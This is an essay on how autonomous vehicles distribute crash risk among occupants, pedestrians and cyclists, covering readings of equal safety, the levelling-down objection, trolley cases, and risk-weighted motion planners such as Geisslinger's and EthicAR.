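Recommendation 6 extends this approach to dilemmas. The members thought it might be impermissible to let a vehicle actively choose to hit a particular individual. They also doubted that anyone could pinpoint when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. So they did not prescribe who should be hit, and treated dilemmas as extreme cases of the risk management a vehicle does all the time. A vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the vehicle followed the principles of risk-sharing throughout the events that led to the crash, complied with the group's other ethical and legal principles, and could not reasonably have prevented the dilemma. An AV that drove too fast past a row of parked cars would fail this test regardless of whom it then hit.

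### How ordinary driving shares out risk

The group's approach depends on the idea that a vehicle distributes risk whenever it moves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, describe this as a statistical trolley dilemma. Imagine that AVs regularly pass between a cyclist on one side and an oncoming van on the other, and that engineers can choose between two lane positions. Over 100 million passes, they expect these deaths (invented figures):

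| Lane position | Cyclists killed | Vehicle occupants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 3 | 1 |
| Closer to the van | 1 | 2 |

Whoever sets the lane position for the whole fleet chooses between four deaths, mostly of cyclists, and three deaths, mostly of occupants. As in the original trolley problem, somebody will die either way, and the decision affects who.

The bull bar is an older example of a car feature that shifts risk onto people outside the car. This metal frame on the front protects the bodywork but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, even though the driver who fits it doesn't intend to injure anybody.

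A 2014 patent by Google engineers, including Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov as one of two inventors, describes a car that adjusts its lane position to move away from a truck on one side, even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. It also describes leaving more room for vulnerable road users. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) cites the patent as evidence that manufacturers could build in different moral approaches, perhaps without realising it.

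The argument shows that designers cannot avoid choosing how to distribute risk, since copying the distribution that human drivers produce is also a choice. But it doesn't follow that risk should be distributed equally. Santoni de Sio acknowledges this gap when he lists as an open question exactly why it is wrong for some road users to face more risk than others.

One answer, from Berkey, is that those who create danger should bear more of it where possible. Car occupants impose serious danger on others for their own benefit, whereas cyclists impose much less and pedestrians almost none. This is a good reason to object when cyclists face six times the risk of car occupants, but it also supports giving cyclists and pedestrians more safety than occupants, which goes further than the expert group did.

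### Where people place a car between two risks

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl surveyed 1,807 people in Germany about how an AV should distribute risk. The sample matched the population by age, sex and federal state. Each participant saw a picture of a yellow AV between two other road users and used a slider with 99 steps to move it left or right. The researchers told participants that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that a smaller gap made one more likely. The middle position made a collision least likely overall, and red bars under the vehicles showed how the probabilities changed.

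The experiment tested whether people wanted the AV to avoid collisions or also to consider how many people a collision would kill. These aims can conflict. Krügel and Uhl give the example of a choice between a one-half chance that one person dies and a one-third chance that two people die. The second option makes a fatal collision less likely but raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.67.

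When each of the other cars had one passenger, participants left the AV almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more passengers, they moved the AV towards the other car, although this made a collision more likely. In the researchers' regression, going from equal numbers to five passengers against one shifted the AV about 9 steps when it was empty and about 6.5 steps when participants imagined riding in it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

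Participants were therefore willing to accept a little extra risk to protect a larger number of strangers. In earlier surveys, by contrast, people preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when the danger to themselves is small than when they face certain death. To check that participants had understood the task, they followed up with 108 of them, and 92% correctly said that the middle position was the safest for the AV. But participants had nothing to lose, so the researchers propose repeating the experiment with people who lose money if "their" vehicle crashes.

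In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to eight countries and almost 11,000 participants. Answers were very similar across cultures, and the vast majority of participants did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

The German results give only weak support to equal safety for cyclists. When the AV drove between a cyclist and a car with one passenger, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.088). Participants moved the AV closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car rose. Cyclists usually ride alone, so a fleet that followed these answers would shift risk onto them whenever the car on the other side was full. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on such judgements. A manufacturer that did so might breach the no-group-worse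 condition even though it had followed the public's preferences.

The experiment does not show that the public rejects equal safety. Participants judged a single pass and never saw how many cyclists and occupants would die over millions of passes. Every collision killed everyone involved, so the experiment left out the main reason for giving cyclists more room, their greater vulnerability to injury. Also, 78% of the participants drove at least twice a week, so they were mostly used to seeing the road as drivers.

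### Four readings of equal safety

"Equal safety" can mean several things, and they can favour different policies. Suppose that in one country, car occupants spend 100 units of time on the road, pedestrians 20 and cyclists 5, where a unit is ten million hours. Regulators can choose between three policies for programming AVs. The table shows each group's deaths per unit of time, with invented figures:

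| Policy | Occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AVs | 2 | 6 | 12 | 380 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 | 190 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 13 | 185 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 212.5 |

Total deaths are the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its exposure. For B, the total is 100 × 0.2 + 20 × 5 + 5 × 13 = 185. B saves the most lives, but 65 cyclists die instead of 60.

Let *b* be a group's death rate before AVs arrived and *r* its rate afterwards. The four readings then work as follows:

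| Reading | What it requires | Policies it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk per exposure | *r* is the same for every group | None exactly, but C comes closest |
| Equal proportional improvement | *r* ÷ *b* is the same for every group, and below 1 | A |
| No-group-worse condition | *r* is no higher than *b* for any group | A and C |
| Priority to the worst-off | The highest *r* is as low as possible | C |

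Policy A halves every group's risk, so a cyclist still faces six times the risk of a car occupant. Equal proportional improvement preserves any existing inequality, so it appeals mainly to people who think the present distribution is fair.

Policy C cuts the risk by 25% for occupants, 58% for pedestrians and 79% for cyclists, which makes the three rates nearly equal. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, also leads to C when applied to groups, because the highest rate is 2.5 under C, 6 under A and 13 under B.

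The no-group-worse condition is the least demanding reading. It rules out B but allows both A and C. It would even allow a policy that reduced occupants' risk to almost nothing and left the risk to pedestrians and cyclists unchanged.

The expert group combined two of these ideas. Its Recommendation 1 contains the no-group-worse condition, which excludes B. Its Recommendation 5 is meant to reduce strong disparities in risk per exposure, which favours C over A. The group did not demand exact equality.

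### Whether equal safety costs lives

Policy A leads to five more deaths than B, and C leads to 27.5 more than B. A defender of harm minimisation can reasonably ask why anyone should die for a more even distribution, especially since most people care more about surviving than about how their risk compares with other people's.

Part of the answer is that choosing B over A would save 80 car occupants but lead to the deaths of 40 pedestrians and 35 cyclists, which the totals don't show. Consider someone who has no car and spends equal amounts of time walking and cycling. Their average risk is 9 before AVs arrive. A would halve it, whereas B would leave it at 9 while making car passengers ten times safer, even though this person would have to share the streets with the new technology.

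Koopman and Widen object to judging AVs by net risk alone. Their criteria for acceptable safety include both a lower overall risk than comparable human driving and limits on the transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International in 2025 that a developer should first meet every constraint and may then optimise for whatever it likes, whether safety or profit. In the example, the no-group-worse constraint rules out B, and a developer whose goal is to save lives then chooses A.

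A supporter of B can reply that most people move between groups, driving to work, walking to the shops and cycling at weekends. Someone who divides their time in the same way as the whole population faces a slightly lower risk under B (1.48) than under A (1.52). Berkey similarly argues that minimising total harm tends to equalise people's risks, because nobody can predict who will be where in a conflict, but his claim is about the occupants of vehicles. This reasoning is weaker for people who cycle every day or cannot drive, because they know in advance which group they will be in.

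Designers may also have better options than the three in the table. If they took B and made the AVs slow down near cyclists, they might reduce the cyclists' rate from 13 to 12 without endangering anyone else. Total deaths would fall to 180, and no group would be worse off than before, though passengers' trips would take a few seconds longer. *Equal safety* and saving lives conflict only when the developer has no such improvements left to make.

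Some evidence suggests that an AV can share risk more widely without taking on much more itself. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes simulations in which an AV accounted for its own risk, other people's risk or everyone's. Accounting for everyone's risk instead of only its own slightly increased the risk to the AV and greatly reduced the risk to others. Accounting only for other people's risk worked badly because it put too much risk on the AV. These results come from simulated traffic scenarios and are not injury counts, but they suggest that an AV that accounts only for its own risk misses chances to protect other people with little added risk to itself.

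Requiring equal safety is harder to defend if it delays the introduction of AVs. Suppose B is ready now and A will take another year. Waiting would avoid five additional cyclist deaths, but 195 lives would be lost. Berkey accepts that if the only alternative were to keep things as they are, we should prefer a policy that makes everyone safer, even if wealthier people gain much more. He doubts that manufacturers face this choice, and his concession wouldn't cover B, which makes cyclists less safe. A regulator could allow vehicles programmed according to B on motorways, where nobody cycles, and keep them off city streets until the manufacturer had fixed the problem. This would lose some of the benefit, but probably far less than a complete ban.

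### The levelling-down objection

If policy C were changed to raise occupants' risk from 1.5 to 2.5, for example by removing their airbags, all three groups would face the same risk. A hundred more people would die, and no pedestrian or cyclist would be any safer. Yet a rule requiring exactly equal risk per exposure would, absurdly, accept this policy and reject A, B and C.

Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, making some people worse off seems an improvement in one way even when it helps nobody. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts this but denies that it is absurd. Something can be better in one respect and much worse overall, and an egalitarian can care about people's lives as well as equality. This defends equality as one value among several, but not as a rule that a regulator should enforce without weighing other values.

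The no-group-worse condition forbids removing the airbags, since that would raise occupants' risk above 2, its level before AVs. But it would permit raising their risk from 1.5 to 2, which narrows the gap and leaves no group worse off than before AVs, but kills 50 people for no benefit. The expert group should have added that a manufacturer may reduce one group's safety only if another group gains from it.

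AVs cannot remove every danger, so levelling down could become tempting in practice. If a third of cyclists' deaths come from falls and other crashes without cars, their rate cannot drop below 4, however well AVs drive. Exact equality would then require raising the risk for car occupants to at least 4, twice the original rate. The expert group avoids this problem in its cyclist example by assuming that cars are involved in a substantial proportion of the deaths and by asking for a lower ratio of harm to exposure rather than an identical one.

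Berkey avoids the objection by giving priority to reducing deaths and injuries and distributing risk equally only as far as this allows. Equality then has little influence. If his ordering is applied strictly to the example, B is the right choice because it kills five fewer people than A. Berkey might resist this result, since he also thinks it may be wrong for an AV to swerve into one pedestrian to protect several occupants. But he does not say how many additional deaths he would accept to protect people outside the car.

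Giving priority to the worst-off also avoids levelling down, because hurting car occupants does nothing for cyclists. But maximin takes this priority to an extreme. It implies that rates of 2, 2.4 and 2.4 are better than policy C, even though 50 more occupants would die to save 2.5 other people.

A regulator could give cyclists a more moderate priority by counting each cyclist's death somewhat more heavily when comparing policies. B is the best policy at a weight of 1, A is best above about 1.14, and C is best above about 2.3. So even a small priority for cyclists is enough to reject B, while choosing C over A requires a strong one. Giving cyclists' deaths extra weight seems to conflict with the expert group's assurance that nobody's safety would count for more. The best defence is that the extra weight reflects the greater risk cyclists already bear, and would disappear if their risk fell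 to everyone else's level.

### Choosing the groups, the exposure and the baseline

A company could also make its figures look fair by choosing how to calculate them. Suppose it reports pedestrians and cyclists together as "people outside vehicles". Before AVs, this combined group had 180 deaths in 25 units of exposure, a rate of 7.2. Under policy B, it has 165 deaths and a rate of 6.6. B appears to meet the no-group-worse condition, although more cyclists die under it than before.

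Dividing people into smaller groups would reveal such problems, but with a hundred small groups, a few will look worse off by chance even if the AVs are safer for everyone. Deaths are also too rare for precise comparisons. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that AVs have still driven far fewer than the billions of miles needed for strong statistical claims about fatal crashes. It would take even longer to make such claims about wheelchair users, or to repeat the comparison for every software update.

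It also matters whether risk is measured by the hour or by the mile. Before AVs arrive, cyclists face the highest risk per hour. But if occupants travel at 30 mph, cyclists at 10 mph and pedestrians at 3 mph, then occupants suffer 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, cyclists 12 and pedestrians 20, which makes pedestrians the worst-off group. Policy C gives the three groups almost equal risk per hour, but per mile it gives pedestrians about 17 times the risk of occupants.

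Rates per mile make sense for someone who has to get to work and is deciding how to travel, while rates per hour are better for comparing how dangerous it is to be on the street. An advantage of the no-group-worse condition is that its result doesn't depend on this choice, as long as people's travel habits stay the same. It compares each group only with itself, and switching from hours to miles divides that group's rates before and after by the same number, so B fails and A and C pass on either measure.

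Travel habits may change, however. If A made streets feel safer and cyclists' exposure rose from 5 units to 12, 72 cyclists would die instead of 60, even though each hour of cycling would be half as dangerous. The expert group writes about "risk" in Recommendation 1 but "total harm" in its conditions for Recommendation 5. A limit on total harm would count the increase in deaths as a failure and might deter cities from promoting cycling. Applying the condition to the rate of harm per unit of exposure is more sensible.

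Finally, someone has to choose the baseline. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, reports that cyclist mortality varies by a factor of seven between EU countries, so an AV that was too dangerous for cyclists by one country's baseline could pass easily by another's. Bonnefon and the other members also warn that comparing AVs with all human driving makes the automation look safer than it is, because test vehicles may drive mostly in good weather and new cars have safety features that would also help a human driver.

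These problems are reasons to choose the groups, the exposure measure and the baseline before anyone sees the results, and not to let manufacturers make the choice. The expert group wants policymakers to define standard benchmarks in the long term, and asks manufacturers to state clearly which benchmarks they use until then. It also recommends public deliberation, which would give cyclists and disabled people a chance to object to a category that hid their injuries. Harm minimisation shares some of these problems, because even a single total needs a baseline and an exposure measure, but it does not require dividing road users into groups.

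### The vehicle's last-second choice

Recommendation 6 accepts whatever behaviour emerges from fair risk-sharing, but different behaviours can produce the same group figures. Suppose a fleet meets ten dilemmas, each between an older pedestrian in its lane and a younger one beside it. One planner always brakes in its lane and hits the older pedestrian, while another always swerves and hits the younger one. Either way, ten pedestrians are hit, so the two planners look the same in figures that group people by how they travel. Adding age groups would reveal the difference, but regulators would still have to decide what to do about it.

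The expert group can respond that it never meant Recommendation 6 to stand alone. According to Santoni de Sio, a vehicle's behaviour in a dilemma must also respect dignity, which means its design may not discriminate against any person or group, explicitly or implicitly. This would rule out a preference for hitting younger people, much as the German ban does. But the engineer still wouldn't know whether to make the vehicle brake, swerve or draw lots, or whether it should save the greater number.

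Trolley cases may still help here. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends them against four objections, the most familiar being that real vehicles will never encounter such situations. Keeling compares the cases to the ideal gas law. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space, which is false of every real gas, but it still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many of them. Likewise, an imaginary collision can isolate a feature that matters morally in more complicated cases.

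Critics also point out that trolley cases involve certain outcomes, while AVs deal with probabilities. Keeling answers with the standard formula for choosing under risk, in which each action's score is:

Σ *P*(ω) × *u*(*x*)

Here *P*(ω) is the probability that the world is a certain way, for example that the pedestrian will step out, and *u*(*x*) is the moral value of what would then happen. Better sensors and statistics can improve estimates of the probabilities, but engineers still need to know what makes an outcome better or worse, and trolley cases are meant to help with that.

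Another objection is that software trained on data cannot follow rules written for trolley cases. Keeling agrees that this defeats algorithms that take such cases as inputs and produce instructions. But he distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes them right. Philosophers can work out whether fairness or responsibility matters, and engineers can then use their conclusions to design and train the system, without programming the vehicle to do moral philosophy.

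The last objection is that people disagree about morality, so society needs a political compromise instead of a philosopher's answer. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result, but denies that this is enough, because a majority could agree on an immoral rule. This reply also applies to Krügel and Uhl's proposal to train vehicles on public judgements.

One of Keeling's own examples shows that group statistics can leave out a morally relevant difference. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him and save them. Minimising harm requires the AV to kill the motorcyclist, but Keeling thinks it is permissible for it to brake, because there is a moral difference between killing someone and failing to prevent deaths. A no-group-worse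 condition does not reflect this difference, because a motorcyclist's death counts the same under it however he died.

Keeling's method depends on people's intuitions, which may be unreliable for strange cases, and not everyone will share his view of the motorcyclist. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, says philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison with trolley cases is useful. But supporters of equal safety need some way to settle the questions their statistics leave open, and imagining specific cases is a sensible way to look for one.

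Several such rules have been proposed. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that an AV should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He holds this even assuming that one should divert the trolley in the standard case, because he thinks moral and legal responsibilities also matter. In Japan, IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* focus on who took the risk. Under these guidelines, if someone dashes in front of an AV, it should give priority to its passenger and to a pedestrian standing peacefully on the pavement. If the person who dashed out dies, the creator of the driving system should not be criminally responsible, also under the guidelines.

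Either rule can be combined with equal safety. The rule would determine what the AV does in the last second, and the group figures would show whether it hurts some people too often. If a no-swerving rule led to more deaths among children, the manufacturer could keep the rule and make its vehicles drive more slowly where children play. This is better than correcting the figures during emergencies, which could mean steering towards an adult because too many children had already died that year.

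Equal safety also leaves some everyday decisions open. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 AV experts about a car approaching a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its current speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the traffic rule and weighed comfort and efficiency differently. A target for cyclists' injuries would require the manufacturer to make close passes less common, but would not determine whether this car should cross the line or wait.

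## Motion planning that spreads risk among road users

The car's motion planner has to settle that question by scoring the available paths. A typical planner repeats a cycle several times a second. It generates many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and predicts where everyone nearby will probably go. It then estimates each person's risk on each path, scores the paths, and follows the one with the lowest score until the next cycle. Harm minimisation adds up everyone's risks, while researchers who want a fairer distribution combine them differently.

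### Leben's maximin rule and Keeling's objection

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one such change in 2017. He based it on the work of John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they did not know what place they would have in society. Rawls argued that they would choose by maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. In Leben's application to collisions, the vehicle estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre for which the lowest chance is highest.

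In Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), John Danaher considers four pedestrians who stumble into the road in front of an AV with one passenger. If the AV brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of surviving, while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. Leben's procedure chooses the manoeuvre with the higher minimum chance of survival. That minimum is 5% for braking and 1% for swerving, so the AV brakes and hits all four pedestrians. When two manoeuvres tie, the procedure sets the tied values aside and compares the next-lowest chances, and if nothing separates the manoeuvres, it picks one at random.

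Braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving to about 1.0. Under the rule, the AV brakes, which raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points but adds almost three expected deaths. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the AV would swerve, and no crash model is accurate enough to distinguish such small chances.

Leben replies that the result might seem less strange to people who really did not know who they would turn out to be. But someone equally likely to be any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the AV brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves. A self-interested person in that position has good reason to choose swerving.

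Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the maximin rule. He draws on a standard principle of rational choice, which says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would accept some small enough chance of C to get A instead of settling for B. People accept a tiny risk of death in this way when they cross a street to buy a coffee. Someone who applied maximin strictly would stay at home, because death, however unlikely, is worse than having no coffee. Keeling also points out that Rawls was concerned with how to distribute goods that everybody needs. Survival is one of these goods, but it is less obvious that a chance of survival is.

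These are strong objections to using maximin as the only rule, though a planner could still give the worst-off person some extra weight. Maximin also does not remove the disadvantages that harm minimisation creates. In Goodall's helmet case, the car hits the helmeted rider under both rules.

In his later book *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) defends maximin as the best solution to the problem of getting self-interested individuals to cooperate. He argues against training machines on human moral judgements because they would also learn people's biases, such as a preference for familiar people and relatives. This is a good reason to be wary of a planner that copies survey answers, but it doesn't show that maximin is the right alternative.

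### Three paths past a cyclist

A simple example shows how much depends on the way a planner combines risks. Suppose an AV with one occupant can take three paths past a cyclist, with these invented risks:

| Path | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path 1, on which the cyclist bears seven times the occupant's risk. A maximin planner picks path 2. A planner that requires strict equality picks path 3, even though both people would be safer on path 2, so the levelling-down objection applies to software as well as to policy.

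Instead of choosing one principle, designers can include all three in the cost:

cost = *a* × total + *b* × highest + *c* × difference

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* then determine the path:

| Weights (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Cost of path 1 | Cost of path 2 | Cost of path 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 77 | 78 | 102 | Path 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 15 | 18 | Path 2 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 45 | 19 | 18 | Path 3 |

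With the other two weights at 1, the planner switches to path 1 once the weight on the total exceeds 7, and to path 3 once the weight on the difference exceeds 4. None of these weights is specific to cyclists, but they determine how much risk the cyclist bears. Designers can rule out path 3 by making the planner discard any path that is worse for everyone than another path. This rule can't settle the choice between paths 1 and 2, because the occupant is safer on one and the cyclist on the other.

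### How the Geisslinger planner works

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) of the Technical University of Munich present a planner they built to put the European expert group's recommendations into practice. It combines five principles: a maximum acceptable risk, low overall risk, equality, priority for the worst-off, and responsibility. They released the code, and later researchers have used the planner as a starting point.

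In each cycle the planner first samples many paths and estimates everyone's risk on each. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability of a collision. The harm *H*, from 0 to 1, comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to American crash records:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ come from the crash data, and *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Δ*v* is the sudden change in a person's speed, which the planner calculates from both parties' speeds and masses and the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 22 mph hits a 90 kg cyclist and bicycle crossing its path at 11 mph, the cyclist's speed changes by about 23 mph and the car's by less than 1.5 mph. The researchers fitted separate versions of the formula for people with and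 without a vehicle body around them. *H* is the severity, and a person's risk on the whole path is the highest risk they face at any moment.

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible paths, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. It chooses only from the best level available. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the risk limit and staying behind would not, the AV stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. Among valid paths, the planner weighs risk against progress and comfort. If no path is valid, it chooses based on risk alone.

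The other four principles are terms in the risk cost. For *n* road users with risks *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, the term for low overall risk is the average:

*J*_B = Σ *R*ᵢ / *n*

The equality term is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over all pairs:

*J*_E = Σ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

The term for the worst-off is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1:

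*J*_M = (max *H*ᵢ)^*γ*

The responsibility term counts a share *r*ᵢ of each person's risk, from 0 up to but not including 1, according to how far that person is responsible for the danger:

*J*_R = Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

The complete risk cost is:

*J*_risk = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

Because the planner subtracts the last term, it gives less weight to risks that people have brought on themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues do not intend this discount to ever reward the planner for endangering someone when no one else benefits. But their formula divides the overall risk by *n* but not the discount. With two road users and a responsibility of 0.6, the responsible person's risk would have a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the planner would prefer a path that put them in more danger. Dividing the discount by *n* as well would fix this.

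### Value judgements inside the formulas

Unlike Leben's rule, the worst-off term ignores probability. A path with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal collision scores as badly on this term as a path with a one-in-ten chance. The power *γ* is meant to compensate for this. If the greatest possible harm is 0.5, the term equals 0.5 when *γ* is 1 and only about 0.001 when *γ* is 10. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the same collision adds 0.0005 to a person's risk, so even when every principle has the same weight, *γ* can determine whether the worst-off term dominates the other terms or hardly matters.

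The equality term can also lead to levelling down. In the three-path example, suppose the greatest possible harm is the same on every path and nobody is responsible for the danger. With equal weights the planner picks path 2, but if *w*_E is more than one and a half times *w*_B, it picks path 3. Kirchmair and Paulo made a related criticism of the planner in 2023. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may conflict in certain situations. A weighted sum exists to resolve such conflicts, so they are hardly a fault in themselves, but somebody has to justify the weights.

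Geisslinger and colleagues do not set values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They think all road users should agree on them, but also suggest that different countries or even individuals might want different settings. Individual settings would be hard to reconcile with fairness to people outside the car. A passenger who chose a high weight for overall risk and a low one for equality could move the AV from path 2 to path 1 without the cyclist having any say.

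The harm formula contains moral choices too. The researchers leave out age, sex and quality of life, which fits the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics. The planner therefore assigns an 80-year-old pedestrian the same harm as a 30-year-old in the same collision. This avoids directing risk at the younger pedestrian for being less fragile, but it underestimates the danger to the older one. The researchers also made the formula treat impacts on either side of a car equally, because the crash data would otherwise have biased it against front-seat passengers. The correction was sensible, and it shows that fitting a formula to data does not make it neutral.

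Responsibility is the hardest principle to put into software. The planner calculates where each person could go while obeying traffic law. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the person may be responsible for it. Drivers always carry a little responsibility, because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. A driver who runs into the car in front carries more. The researchers acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. They leave the question of how much responsibility each kind of violation should carry to future research.

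### Results for occupants, other road users and vulnerable road users

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing motion planners. Some were recordings of real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and the researchers had designed others to be dangerous. They weighted all the principles equally in their planner and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the AV's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the AV.

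Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest values for each group:

| Group | Ethical planner compared with the selfish one |
|---|---|
| The AV | Similar risk |
| All other road users | Clearly lower risk |
| Vulnerable road users | Clearly lower risk, with the largest benefit |

The ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the AV, reducing their risk by more than it increased the AV's. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than other road users because collisions injure them more severely. The planner thus reduced the inequality in risk without removing it, much as the expert group had recommended.

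The simulated crashes provide weaker support. Vulnerable road users again suffered less total harm in these collisions with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, but for all other road users together, the harm was about the same with both. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. If the errors are large enough to hide most of the benefit, the improvement in estimated risk is weak evidence of how many people the planner would protect.

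### Risk from other people's points of view

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a 2026 study of collective risk, criticises the Geisslinger planner for estimating risk only from the AV's perspective. Suppose an AV overtakes a car through its blind spot and then pulls in front. The AV has tracked the car closely and can predict its movements, so it calculates a low risk. But the other driver has not seen the AV and may move into its path. The researchers therefore built a planner that estimates how uncertain other people are about what the AV will do.

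The researchers compared three versions, which respectively minimised the AV's own risk, other people's risk, and the average of the two, called the collective risk. All three were also designed to keep the AV to its route and speed. The researchers used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging traffic and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the version that considered only the AV's risk and three times with each of the others, assuming low, moderate and high uncertainty about the AV's movements in turn.

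Compared with the version that accounted for only the AV's risk, the collective version increased that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the AV-only version turned left before an approaching car reached the junction, while the collective version stopped to let the car pass. Such caution delayed passengers little, as the AV covered only about 1% less distance on average at T-junctions.

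The figures do not show whether the benefit went to cyclists, pedestrians or people in other cars, and average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. The researchers also set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other road users expect an AV to do are still at an early stage. A real AV would have to estimate whether a cyclist had noticed it, and a wrong estimate might lead it to drive assertively around one who had not.

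### Training a planner to limit risk

Developers can also use these cost terms when they train software instead of writing out a complete planner. Li and Okhrin (2025) did this in *Learning to Drive Ethically* with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for making progress at a suitable speed and reaching its destination. It must also keep a separate cost below a fixed limit. This cost combines the Geisslinger terms for overall risk, equality and the worst-off, but leaves out responsibility.

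Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the software learns little from them. Li and Okhrin therefore made it practise more often on the moments it had judged least accurately, many of them dangerous. When they removed this step, the software failed to stay within the cost limit during training. They trained EthicAR on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo's public data and tested it on 75 others. At the strictest limit, the average risks were:

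| Version | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| EthicAR, counting only its own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Simpler system with no risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |

Counting everyone's risk also made the AV itself safer, perhaps because keeping away from other people prevents collisions that would harm its occupants. In one of Li and Okhrin's scenarios, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a queue of oncoming traffic, while the comparison systems tried to overtake.

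However, counting everyone's risk did not always make the AV safer. At the loosest limit, the version that counted only the AV's risk was safer for the AV (0.025 compared with 0.031). In a variant without memory of earlier moments, counting everyone's risk put other people at more risk than counting only the AV's (0.213 compared with 0.158 at the strictest limit). Software given a fair objective may not learn fair behaviour, so developers have to check its behaviour as well as its objective.

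Li and Okhrin describe their cost as treating all road users equally, but their rewards make a distinction. The software loses 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. The separate cost makes the software more cautious around people, so the equal penalties don't mean that it treats hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road as equally bad. Still, a value judgement can enter a learned system this way, as an ordinary training setting. An inspector would have to look for it in the rewards, because the finished neural network contains no line of code that compares the two events.

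### Giving road users claims of different strength

The planners described so far combine people's risks without ranking the people. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) do rank them, using an approach they call ethical valence theory. Everyone near the AV has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the AV to protect them. A "moral profile" determines how the AV balances the claims of its passengers against those of people outside.

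The researchers give an example ranking based on age and mode of travel. Children on foot come first, followed by older pedestrians, child passengers, older passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. They based the ranking partly on the Moral Machine, which they take to show that Western societies prefer to spare the young and vulnerable, although its visitors ranked older people near the bottom.

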